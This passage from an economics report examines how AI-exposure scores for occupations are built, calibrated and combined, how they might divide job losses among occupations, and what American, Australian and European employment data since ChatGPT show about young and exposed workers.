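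The second feature is calibration, which gives each model a weight so that the combined ratings come as close as possible to observed use of Claude. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Because about 92% of tasks have a usage score of zero, the closest fit favours the model with the lowest ratings. One model received just over half of the weight, and two received none.

| Version | Average task score | Workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 | Exposure of highest-paid fifth of workers divided by that of lowest-paid fifth |
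|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 0.35 | 36.2 million | 2.8 |
| Neither feature | 0.47 | 69.0 million | 2.9 |
| Context only | 0.31 | 39.0 million | 3.9 |
| Calibration only | 0.38 | 49.9 million | 4.7 |
| Both features | 0.26 | 30.1 million | 4.9 |

Under proportional allocation, the last column also shows how many times faster the highest-paid fifth would lose jobs than the lowest-paid fifth. The average score is a poor guide to this ratio. Compared with the 2023 ratings, the version with neither feature has an average a third higher but almost the same ratio, while the calibrated version without context has a similar average but a much higher ratio.

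The ratio rises mainly because low scores fall by a larger percentage than high ones. With both features, average exposure falls from 0.18 in the 2023 ratings to 0.09 in the lowest-paid fifth, and from 0.50 to 0.42 in the highest-paid fifth. These drops are nearly equal, so the effect resembles subtracting a constant from every score. The Irish study's income results hardly changed when Doorley and colleagues used a second index, but this comparison shows that results for income groups can also depend on the score.

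The scores of single occupations can change much more. Between the 2023 ratings and the version with both features, the score for court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86. Court reporters would lose jobs at 1.8 times the rate of paralegals under the first set of scores, but at about a quarter of their rate under the second. Even so, the two sets have a rank correlation of 0.91 across all occupations.

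There is some evidence that the new scores are better. The version with both context and calibration has a correlation of 0.69 with Claude use by occupation, compared with 0.64 for the 2023 ratings. The rank correlations are both about 0.70, so the improvement is in the spacing between scores, which matters for dividing job losses. But the improvement is small, and the researchers had fitted this version to Claude's data. Calibration also brings in the bias of Claude's user base, so they recommend the uncalibrated version with context for describing what AI can do.

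The new scores do better on a check that doesn't use Claude's data. All four versions separated physical from non-physical tasks better than the 2023 ratings did. This is evidence that the new scores can tell roofing from bookkeeping, for example, but not that they can make harder distinctions, such as between paralegals and accountants, for which Mouchel and colleagues had no outside human ratings. They also can't tell which part of the context changed the scores, because they only tested the parts together.

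### The weight on software not yet built

Most of the difference between the new ratings and the 2023 ratings comes from tasks that would need additional software or image capabilities. The 2023 ratings put 41% of tasks in these categories, while the seven models with context put 12 to 24% in them. Compared with GPT-4, six of the seven classified more tasks as ones that a chatbot could speed up without additional software.

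The comparison therefore depends on how much these extra categories count. The table shows how many millions of American workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5 under different weights:

| Weight on the extra categories | 2023 ratings | Context only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With a weight of 0, more workers count as exposed under the version with both features than under the 2023 ratings, and with a weight of 1 far fewer do. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.92 at a weight of one half but only 0.54 at a weight of 0, so the choice would also change which occupations lose the most jobs.

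Records of AI use cannot show which weight is right. Of the five weights that Mouchel and colleagues tried, the one with the highest correlation with Claude use was 0.5 for the 2023 ratings, 0 for the version with context only, and 0.25 for the version with both features. Even if one weight had been best for all three, that would only show that it fitted how people used Claude in 2025.

The weight should be 0 for describing which workers a chatbot can help today, but for dividing future job losses it should be based on a forecast of how soon companies will have the missing software.

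### The BLS categories

In August 2026 the BLS responded to the disagreement among scores by combining five of them. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Three of the five are capability scores: AIOE, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and a score by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply the same 2023 rubric. The other two are usage scores, from Anthropic and Microsoft.

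The BLS first converts each score into a percentile rank, which is the percentage of occupations with a strictly lower score. Eloundou and colleagues published six totals, three from people and three from GPT-4, so the BLS ranks occupations on each total and takes the median rank. For the 75 occupations that lack a score from at least one source, it estimates the missing ranks statistically from the other sources and the broad occupational group.

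Each occupation then gets two numbers, the median of its three capability ranks and the median of its two usage ranks. If its capability ranks are 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90 and its usage ranks are 0.40 and 0.70, the two numbers are 0.85 and 0.55. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of numbers into the four categories.

Taking the median of the three capability scores limits the influence of an outlier, such as a very low rank from one source. The median of the two usage scores is just their average, which doesn't limit outliers in this way. The sources are also not fully independent. Two of the three capability scores use the same rubric, and Anthropic's usage score counts only tasks marked feasible in the 2023 ratings. A weakness in that rubric could therefore affect three of the five sources.

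BLS says the categories do not forecast employment or wages, or estimate productivity, the probability of adoption or how many workers AI will replace. They also don't distinguish automation from augmentation. Every category is relative to other occupations, and a low category does not mean an occupation is safe. The capability scores assume AI no more advanced than that of mid-2023.

### Why ranks cannot serve as weights

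Percentile ranks put different scores on a common scale, but they discard the spacing between scores, which proportional allocation depends on. In the four-occupation economy, builders have a rank of 0, nurses 0.25, programmers 0.5 and clerks 0.75. Using these ranks as weights would give rates of loss of 0%, 6.4%, 12.7% and 19.1%. The clerks' rank would be the same whether their score was 0.61 or 1, because both are above the programmers' 0.6.

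Ranks also depend on how finely the classification divides the work. Suppose a new edition splits the 300 nurses into three specialties of 100 people each, with scores of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21. With six occupations instead of four, the specialties have ranks of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, and they lose 3.5%, 7% and 10.5% of their jobs. One group of nurses would lose jobs at three times the rate of another because of a difference of 0.02 in their scores.

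Ties cause a similar problem. If a quarter of all occupations have a usage score of zero, they all get a rank of 0, while the next occupation gets a rank of 0.25, even if it has hardly any AI use.

The four categories are no easier to use as weights, because they don't specify how much faster a "very high" occupation should lose jobs than a "moderate" one. They are most useful for identifying occupations that several sources place near the top or bottom.

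A researcher who wants to use several scores can instead repeat the division with each score that has a meaningful zero and report the range, as the IZA World of Labor piece recommends for exposure estimates in general. In the first table of this section, clerks lose between 16% and 26% of their jobs, programmers between 14% and 22%, and nurses between 2% and 5%. These ranges support the conclusion that clerks and programmers would lose jobs faster than nurses, but they don't show whether clerks or programmers would lose jobs faster.

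## Do the losses stay in the exposed occupations?

Even a correct division of lost jobs among occupations would not show who ends up unemployed. A clerk who loses a job may take one that a shop assistant would otherwise have got, and the person still looking for work a year later may come from an occupation with a low exposure score. How often this happens depends on which jobs the displaced workers can move into, how many of those jobs are vacant and how many other people want them.

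*Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) modelled workers' moves between 464 American occupations using two older sets of scores: Frey and Osborne's probabilities of computerisation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' scores of suitability for machine learning.

### Sharing out a fixed number of jobs

The proportional rule starts from a total job loss. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues instead keep the total number of jobs fixed and let automation change which occupations they are in. An earlier version of the study, *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), gives the rule in full. It treats an occupation's score as the share of its working hours that employers no longer need. It then adds up the remaining hours and divides them equally among all workers, so that everyone has a shorter week and the number of jobs stays the same:

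new demand = old demand × (1 − score) ÷ (1 − average score)

The average is weighted by employment. Occupations that score above it shrink, and those that score below it grow.

In the earlier four-occupation economy, the average score is 0.28. The table compares the fixed-jobs rule with the proportional rule. In the fourth column, AI takes over all the exposed time. In the last two, it takes over a quarter of that time, or 7% of all working hours:

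| Occupation | Workers | Score | Fixed jobs, all exposed time | Fixed jobs, a quarter of exposed time | Proportional rule, 70 jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 200 | 0.8 | −72% | −14% | −20% |
| Programmers | 100 | 0.6 | −44% | −9% | −15% |
| Nurses | 300 | 0.2 | +11% | +2% | −5% |
| Builders | 400 | 0 | +39% | +8% | 0% |

If AI takes over all the exposed time, a 40-hour week falls to 28.8 hours, and about 189 of the 1,000 jobs move from clerks and programmers to nurses and builders. If it takes over only a quarter of that time, the week falls to 37.2 hours and about 37 jobs move.

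The two rules rank the occupations in the same order, but errors in the scores affect their results differently. Halving every score doesn't change the proportional division, but it makes every gain and loss smaller under the fixed-jobs rule. Adding 0.1 to every score makes each gain and loss in the fourth column about 16% larger but doesn't change which occupations grow. The arbitrary zero point that decided whether Irish health professionals lost any jobs would therefore matter less under the fixed-jobs rule.

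Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues justify the fixed total with long-run evidence that working hours have fallen a lot while unemployment has shown no trend. This evidence is more convincing over a century than over a decade. In the example, AI does none of the builders' work, yet construction firms hire 39% more builders because each works fewer hours. Few employers would respond to office software this way within ten years.

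### How people find new jobs

The model bases the possible moves between occupations on monthly American survey data from January 2010 to January 2017. For each occupation, the researchers calculated what share of the people who left it went to each of the others. They used these shares as a guide to which jobs people would apply for, and assumed that 55% of people changing jobs would otherwise stay in the same occupation.

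The simulation then moves forward in steps of about seven weeks. In each step:

1. Employers dismiss some workers and open some vacancies for ordinary reasons.
2. Occupations with more jobs than the new demand calls for dismiss additional workers, and those with too few open additional vacancies.
3. Each unemployed person applies for one vacancy.
4. Each vacancy with any applicants goes to one of them at random, and the rest stay open.

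The chance that someone applies to an occupation is proportional to its number of vacancies multiplied by the share of past job changers from that person's occupation who went there. Suppose that 55% of clerks who change jobs stay in clerical work, 15% go into programming, 20% into nursing and 10% into building, and that there are now 4 vacancies for clerks, 2 for programmers, 10 for nurses and 30 for builders. Multiplying the shares by the vacancies gives 2.2, 0.3, 2.0 and 3.0, which total 7.5. An unemployed clerk therefore has a 40% chance (3.0/7.5) of applying for a building job and a 29% chance of applying for a clerical job.

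Demand changes along an S-shaped curve over 30 years, with most of the change happening within about ten years. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the observed pattern of moves between occupations with a hypothetical labour market in which anyone can move to any occupation equally easily.

### Unemployment without a fall in total jobs

Under Frey and Osborne's scores, unemployment rises for years even though the economy as a whole needs as many workers as before:

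| | Observed moves | Free movement |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before the change | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Unemployment at its peak | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Long-term unemployment at its peak | 2.6% | About 1.0% |

Long-term unemployment here means more than 27 weeks. The rise comes from a mismatch, with too many applicants in some parts of the labour market and unfilled vacancies in others. The researchers think the mismatch is large because occupations with similar scores tend to be neighbours, so people leaving a shrinking occupation mostly know how to do jobs that are also shrinking. When they shuffled the scores at random among occupations, the results supported this explanation. Unemployment eventually settles at 5.1%, slightly below where it began, because the remaining jobs are in occupations that people can move between more easily.

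In the model, the machine-learning scores cause no noticeable change in total unemployment because they vary so little between occupations. The researchers divided these scores by their maximum of 5 to get shares of hours. Half of all occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50, and if the average is about 3.46, demand for those occupations changes by no more than about 4%. Reading the scores as shares of working time is also unrealistic, because an average of 3.46 out of 5 would mean that machines take over 69% of all work and a 40-hour week shrinks to about 12 hours. The model shows almost no unemployment from this because everyone's hours fall together.

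Occupations with the same score can have very different outcomes. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have a probability of computerisation of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by about 17% among pharmacy aides. These are relative changes, so a rate of 2% would rise to about 2.4% for dispatchers and fall to about 1.7% for pharmacy aides. If workers could move freely between occupations, long-term unemployment would have changed by the same percentage in both.

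Some occupations with high scores fare better than others with low scores. Long-term unemployment falls among statistical technicians, whose probability is above 0.6, because they can easily move into growing occupations. It rises among childcare workers and electricians, whose probabilities are below 0.2, because people from shrinking occupations compete with them for vacancies.

Pharmacy aides' jobs disappear in this model. The model counts unemployed people under the last occupation they worked in, so when an aide finds other work, both the number of aides and their unemployment rate fall. The lost jobs are in the exposed occupations because the researchers used the scores to set demand, but the resulting unemployment can end up in other occupations.

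This difference matters for a study of household incomes. In the Irish study, everyone who lost a job stayed out of work. If many of them had instead found jobs that other people would have taken, a different set of households would have lost income. Under Frey and Osborne's scores, low-paid occupations are more likely to do worse than they would with free movement, while almost all highly paid ones do better. Under the machine-learning scores, pay makes no significant difference, so this result also depends on the choice of score.

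### What the network model leaves out

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge that both sets of scores estimate what is technically possible, not the share of jobs that automation will eliminate, but they treat the scores as shares for simplicity. The size of the rise in unemployment therefore depends on an interpretation they do not defend, and a milder shock would cause a smaller rise.

The model leaves out wages. In a real labour market, employers with unfilled vacancies could offer higher pay, which would attract applicants and reduce the mismatch. The model also leaves out new occupations, and it makes finding work too easy by assuming that people can take jobs anywhere in the country. The researchers chose its parameters to reproduce the relationship between unemployment and vacancies from 2008 to 2018. Choosing them another way changed the exact figures but not the overall pattern.

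The model assumes that employers choose randomly among applicants, so a former dispatcher who applies for an electrician's job is as likely to get it as an experienced electrician. Real employers would usually prefer the electrician, and many places require a licence. The model therefore probably overstates how much displaced workers harm people in skilled trades, and understates how long displaced workers stay unemployed. The risk to childcare workers is more plausible, because fewer formal requirements keep newcomers out.

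### Competition through wages

Displaced workers can also lower other workers' pay. In Koca (2025), *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, workers choose the occupation that suits them best given what each one pays. If AI reduces pay in one occupation, its workers can limit their losses by switching, but they then compete with people already in the occupations they enter. This competition can lower pay even in occupations with low exposure scores.

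Koca estimated the model from the job histories of a 2% sample of people in Germany between 1998 and 2021. The model has 34 occupations and four types of worker, who differ in how productive they are in each occupation. Two types are specialists, with clear strengths in some fields, and two are generalists. Switching also appears to be expensive for office workers. The cost of leaving an occupation is about equal to the average wage for business management, about 90% of it for computing or financial work, and 16% for farming.

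In this model, AI takes over some tasks completely, and workers spend the time saved on the rest. Koca used a language model to score the tasks, and 61% of those in financial and accounting work were rated automatable, compared with 21% in vehicle operation. Output per worker therefore rises by 156% in finance (1/0.39 = 2.56) and by 27% in driving. Prices fall as output grows, and pay in finance falls only if the price of its output drops by more than 61%.

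In the simulation, prices do not fall that far. Average wages rise, and relatively few people leave the most exposed occupations. The largest movement of workers is from manufacturing and construction, the least exposed group, into business, law and administration, the most exposed. Generalists' pay rises relative to that of specialists, who would give up more by switching.

This is almost the reverse of the network model, in which workers leave exposed occupations and crowd into others. The difference comes largely from assumptions about demand. Koca assumes that customers readily buy more of whatever becomes cheaper, so higher productivity can add jobs. A similar model for Denmark, by Valerie Smeets, Lin Tian and Sharon Traiberman, assumes that customers do not easily replace one sector's output with another's. According to Koca, lower-income workers end up worse off in that model. The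 different assumptions probably explain much of the difference in results.

The competition effect seems sound, but its direction is uncertain. If demand for office work grows little as it becomes cheaper, office workers will move to other occupations and push down pay there. If demand grows a lot, people from other occupations will move into office work. Koca's model has no unemployment and describes the labour market after everyone has adjusted, so it can't show how many people would be out of work during the adjustment.

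### Gains for an occupation, losses for its workers

Workers' earnings can fall even when employment in their occupation grows. *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (Papanikolaou, 2025) describes research by Papanikolaou and three colleagues on the earnings of individual Americans between 1980 and 2010. They used patents to separate technologies that replaced routine work from those that helped people do nonroutine work. The second kind increased employment in the affected occupations. New entrants earned more, but the earnings of people already in those occupations fell modestly.

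The losses were greatest among older workers and those who were highly paid for their occupation, probably because their skills applied to the old way of doing the work. Much of the damage came from people losing their jobs and then earning far less elsewhere. If AI has the same effect, current workers could be harmed even in occupations that are estimated to gain jobs, such as engineering in Australia.

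Workers can also gain or lose without changing jobs. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models workers whose skills differ across tasks. When AI changes the mix of tasks in a job, the effects on earnings are large and vary widely between workers. A division of job losses among occupations leaves out these gains and losses.

### Who could cope with losing a job

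Another approach is to leave aside where displaced workers would go and measure how well they could manage. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations that cover about 96% of American workers. It has four parts:

- **Savings.** The median worker's wealth, excluding homes, vehicles and businesses, after subtracting unsecured debt.
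- **Transferable skills.** How closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with large and growing ones counting for more.
- **Local job density.** How many jobs per square mile there are in the areas where its workers live.
- **Age.** The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre measured how far each occupation was from the average on each of the four parts, averaged the results with equal weights, and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100%. A score of 22% means an occupation's average worker has more capacity to adapt than 22% of American workers.

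They compared this index with β from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and found that the two rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. The most exposed quarter of the workforce contains 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median capacity, and 6.1 million in occupations in the lowest quarter. Brookings reports that about 86% of the 6.1 million are women. Some of the most exposed occupations show how much the index can vary:

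| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100% | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29% | 53,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |

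Allocating losses in proportion to β would give financial analysts and office clerks the same rate of job loss, but the analysts would probably find it much easier to recover.

The figure of 6.1 million is less certain than the broad contrast between clerks and professionals. It covers workers in ten occupations, and three of the largest (office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance agents) have capacity scores of 22 to 24%, just below the 25% cut-off. These three account for 3.8 million workers, so a small change in the index could remove more than half of the total. In a book-chapter version of the study, which covers 300 occupations instead of 356, Manning and Aguirre put the number at 3.3 million.

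The index combines the chance of finding another good job with the ability to afford a long search, and savings mainly help with the second. Of the index's four parts, savings correlate most closely with exposure (0.59), while transferable skills correlate much less (0.23). According to Manning and Aguirre, people with more savings suffer less financial distress after losing a job and can search for longer, but there is little evidence that they find better-paid work as a result. The overall correlation therefore reflects exposed workers' ability to withstand unemployment more than their ability to avoid it. Papanikolaou also questions the equal weights and would base them on evidence of how much each factor helps people after a job loss.

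The measure of transferable skills has a weakness that matters particularly for AI, because it counts clerks' skills as transferable to other office jobs even if AI threatens those jobs too. An occupation that the BLS expects to shrink by 10% still counts for 90% of its current size. The network model handles this better, because people in it can only move to occupations with vacancies.

Workers in occupations with high exposure and low capacity are spread fairly evenly across the United States. They make up between 3.1% and 5.2% of workers in 90% of metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerks. Brookings notes that competition from Chinese imports hit certain local labour markets very hard, whereas clerical work is spread widely,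 so displaced clerks may find plenty of other jobs nearby. But the even spread also means that clerical vacancies could become scarce everywhere at once, so those jobs would have to be outside clerical work.

Most of the evidence behind the index comes from local events, such as plant closures, that happened while the rest of the economy was still hiring. Brookings therefore considers the index most informative when a few people lose their jobs and related occupations remain stable. If AI reduced demand for many kinds of office work at the same time, the number of vacancies could matter more than workers' savings or skills. Manning and Aguirre give the example of large numbers of displaced clerks moving into child care. Child care has low exposure to AI, but the newcomers could make its workers more vulnerable too.

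## Have jobs and hiring followed the scores?

By late 2026, almost four years of employment data had accumulated since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers have used this data to check whether more exposed occupations have done worse than less exposed ones. Some find a clear difference, mostly among young workers, and others find little or none.

### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

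Most of these studies use a similar design. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of how AI affects the returns to schooling and experience, is typical. It ranks occupations by AIOE and measures how the difference between the top and bottom quarters changed after November 2022. AIOE suits this purpose because it predates ChatGPT, so its designers could not have fitted it to later events in the labour market. Some researchers repeat the comparison for each month or calendar quarter, which shows when a gap opened and whether it existed before ChatGPT.

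The design measures only relative changes. Suppose an economy has 100 clerks, who are exposed to AI, and 100 builders, who are not. Four different events would produce the same gap of 10 percentage points:

| What happened | Clerks | Builders | Gap | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clerical jobs disappeared | −10% | 0% | −10 points | −10 |
| 15 clerical and 5 building jobs disappeared | −15% | −5% | −10 points | −20 |
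| 5 clerks became builders | −5% | +5% | −10 points | 0 |
| 10 new building jobs appeared | 0% | +10% | −10 points | +10 |

A gap therefore cannot show how many jobs AI has eliminated, or whether it has eliminated any. When displaced workers move into less exposed occupations, as they do in the network model, each worker adds to the gap twice, once as a loss in the old occupation and once as a gain in the new one.

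### Young workers in the United States

The strongest evidence of a gap comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers, and sorted occupations into fifths using GPT-4's β ratings from 2023.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

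The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 16% decline, but that figure came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting whole firms. On the newer, simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since grown to 19%.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. A 19% shortfall among that 57% therefore amounts to only about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

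The results for each fifth give a rough idea of whether the gap grows in proportion to exposure. The table shows employment growth relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points:

| Exposure | Ages 22–25 | Ages 35–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-lowest fifth | +3.9 | +5.0 |
| Middle fifth | −1.3 | +5.3 |
| Second-highest fifth | −14.5 | +0.3 |
| Highest fifth | −17.9 | +0.1 |

If scores rise fairly evenly from one fifth to the next, an effect proportional to the score would make the shortfall grow steadily. Among young workers, the shortfall instead jumps between the middle fifth and the one above, which looks more like a threshold. But each estimate for this age group has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a steadier increase is still possible.

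The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and it fell at least as much in the exposed ones. The Irish study's method divides job losses among people who already have jobs, so it would miss the graduates and other newcomers who aren't hired.

The type of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used Claude's logs to measure how often people in each line of work use AI to automate tasks and how often they use it as an aid. Young workers' employment was about 10% lower for each one-standard-deviation rise in automation. Their employment had no clear relationship with AI's use as an aid, or with the overall amount of use after accounting for both types. This supports the idea behind C-AIOE, that exposure should count for less where AI assists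 workers, though it does not test how C-AIOE measures this.

The 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country, because ADP's clients tend to be larger firms and the sample contains only firms that stayed in it throughout. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps in the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points). They differ for education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did much better in the survey. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey.

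### Slower growth in exposed occupations elsewhere

In *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) found a smaller gap among workers of all ages. Employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth.

The department also modelled employment in 355 occupations from 2015 onwards, using the automation scores from Jobs and Skills Australia. An occupation with a score one standard deviation above average had about 2% less employment by February 2026 than its earlier trend implied. The gap was clearer in recent quarters than just after ChatGPT's release, which would fit with firms taking time to adopt AI.

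But the estimate depends heavily on the choice of exposure score. It was smaller and no longer statistically significant with AIOE, and it was close to zero with Anthropic's observed exposure. It also lost significance when the researchers left out the pandemic years. This dependence on a single score is a reason for caution, since single scores also predicted unemployment risk poorly in Frank, Ahn and Moro's American data.

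In Australia, employment of people aged 20 to 24 has grown slightly faster than that of older workers since ChatGPT's release, so the Australian data do not show the American pattern among the young. The model cannot test whether employment effects rise in proportion to exposure, because DEWR assumed that they do.

Moder and Pommer (2026) found a larger gap in *AI and the US labour market*, a European Central Bank analysis. They sorted American occupations into three groups by C-AIOE, the index that the Irish study used to divide job losses. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% in the high-risk group, which includes economists and graphic designers, and rose by 13% in the low-risk group, which includes electricians and high school teachers. After allowing for differences between industries, they estimated that employment growth was about 15 percentage points lower in the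 high-risk group.

Moder and Pommer describe this as an effect of AI, which is more than their method can show. Their comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, includes the pandemic, and does not account for which employers adopted AI. They report that the gap grew faster after late 2022, but the full 15 points cannot be attributed to chatbots.

Evidence from Europe is mixed. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026), in *Across the Atlantic*, used online career profiles to follow staff at large American and European firms from January 2021 to October 2025. Early-career employment shrank on both continents after 2022, and shrank more in more exposed groups. The declines were similar in size once the researchers removed changes that affected whole firms. But employment changes varied widely among occupations within each exposure group, and among levels of seniority within the same occupation.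 Bagnoli and colleagues also cite a Finnish study that found no clear difference in pay or employment in the first two years after ChatGPT, and a British one that found fewer junior jobs because firms had cut back on hiring.

### Studies that find little change

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, looked at the whole American workforce. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in highly exposed jobs should fall, and more of the unemployed should come from those jobs. Neither had happened, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which the researchers wrote to accompany their 2025 report. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune magazine's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* that a later update also found no disruption. The article raised the possibility that some companies were blaming AI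 for layoffs they would have made anyway.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of American workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. They found no sign that exposed workers were leaving the labour force or moving into less exposed occupations. But on two of their five exposure measures, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by 0.2 and 0.3 points.

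*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Employment in those occupations could still have fallen, because average earnings can rise when firms stop hiring beginners.

In Anthropic's March 2026 report, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among workers with high and low observed exposure. They found no significant rise among the most exposed, but found small negative effects for young workers. They estimated that their method could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point.

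Unemployment is a poor measure of how many jobs have disappeared over several years, because many people who lose a job never become unemployed, and most of those who do are unemployed only briefly. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculate that only about 3% of the jobs lost since ChatGPT's release would show up as unemployment in an average month. They assume that jobs are lost at a steady rate and that nobody who leaves unemployment returns to it. On those assumptions, unemployment would rise by a full percentage point only if roughly a third of exposed jobs were lost.

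Danish evidence is more informative because it includes whether employers encouraged staff to use AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant fall in employment in more exposed occupations, according to DEWR. They also compared workplaces that encouraged AI use with those that did not. Early-career employment in exposed work has declined in Denmark too, but Meng and Chen report that the decline is not concentrated in the workplaces that encourage AI use. If AI were the main cause, the decline would probably be larger there.

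### Hiring and unemployment

Unemployment can stay low in exposed occupations even when jobs there become harder to find. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, studied this with the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They combined exposure scores with a measure of adoption, the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills.

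Highly exposed workers in high-adoption jobs still had lower unemployment than others, mainly because they were less likely to lose their jobs. But since language models arrived, their chances of finding a new job have fallen more than other workers', and their unemployment has risen more. Changes in job-loss rates differed little between groups. Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that these changes have raised the level of unemployment that persists through good and bad years by about 0.2 percentage points. They also see recent signs of recovery in hiring.

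Their results, which come from a different source and cover workers of all ages, support the payroll study's finding about hiring. They also help explain why the studies of total employment found so little. A slowdown in hiring first affects job seekers, who are few compared with people who already have jobs.

The pattern may not hold everywhere. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen cite research from California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates. Meng and Chen cite another study, by Matthew Baird and colleagues, which found that firms adopting GitHub Copilot, an AI programming tool, tended to hire more entry-level software engineers.

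### Interest rates, the pandemic and other explanations

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides exposure, so a gap after 2022 could have other causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brookings reports that Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found job advertisements were already falling faster in exposed occupations in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They thought higher interest rates fitted the timing better than ChatGPT's release did. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* reports similar results.

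Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested whether higher interest rates explain the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduced the shortfall only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could easily miss the effect of higher rates on software firms. The timing is better evidence against this explanation, since the shortfall kept growing after interest rates had stabilized and begun to fall.

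A separate study by the Census Bureau's Lee Tucker used government employment records. As Meng and Chen describe it, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12.4% in more exposed industries relative to less exposed ones, and interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the decline.

The pandemic also distorted the comparison. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the pandemic gain, mostly by November 2022. The other 17 put the most exposed occupations well below their relative position in 2018–2019, so a return to normal cannot explain the whole decline.

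The relative decline for young workers in exposed jobs could still be an ordinary result of weak hiring. Meng and Chen found similar declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before language models. Young people depend on new vacancies more than people with established jobs do, so any general slowdown in hiring affects them first.

Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. When Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth halved to 9.1 points. In a second sample, which included firms present since 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment reduced the shortfall from 19.3 to 5.9 points, and it was no longer statistically significant. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figures are better estimates.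 If AI hurts graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

Remote work raises a similar problem, because many exposed jobs can be done from home and firms may prefer experienced people for remote jobs. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. But in the payroll data, adjusting for their measure of remote work reduced the shortfall only from 17.9 to 15.2 points.

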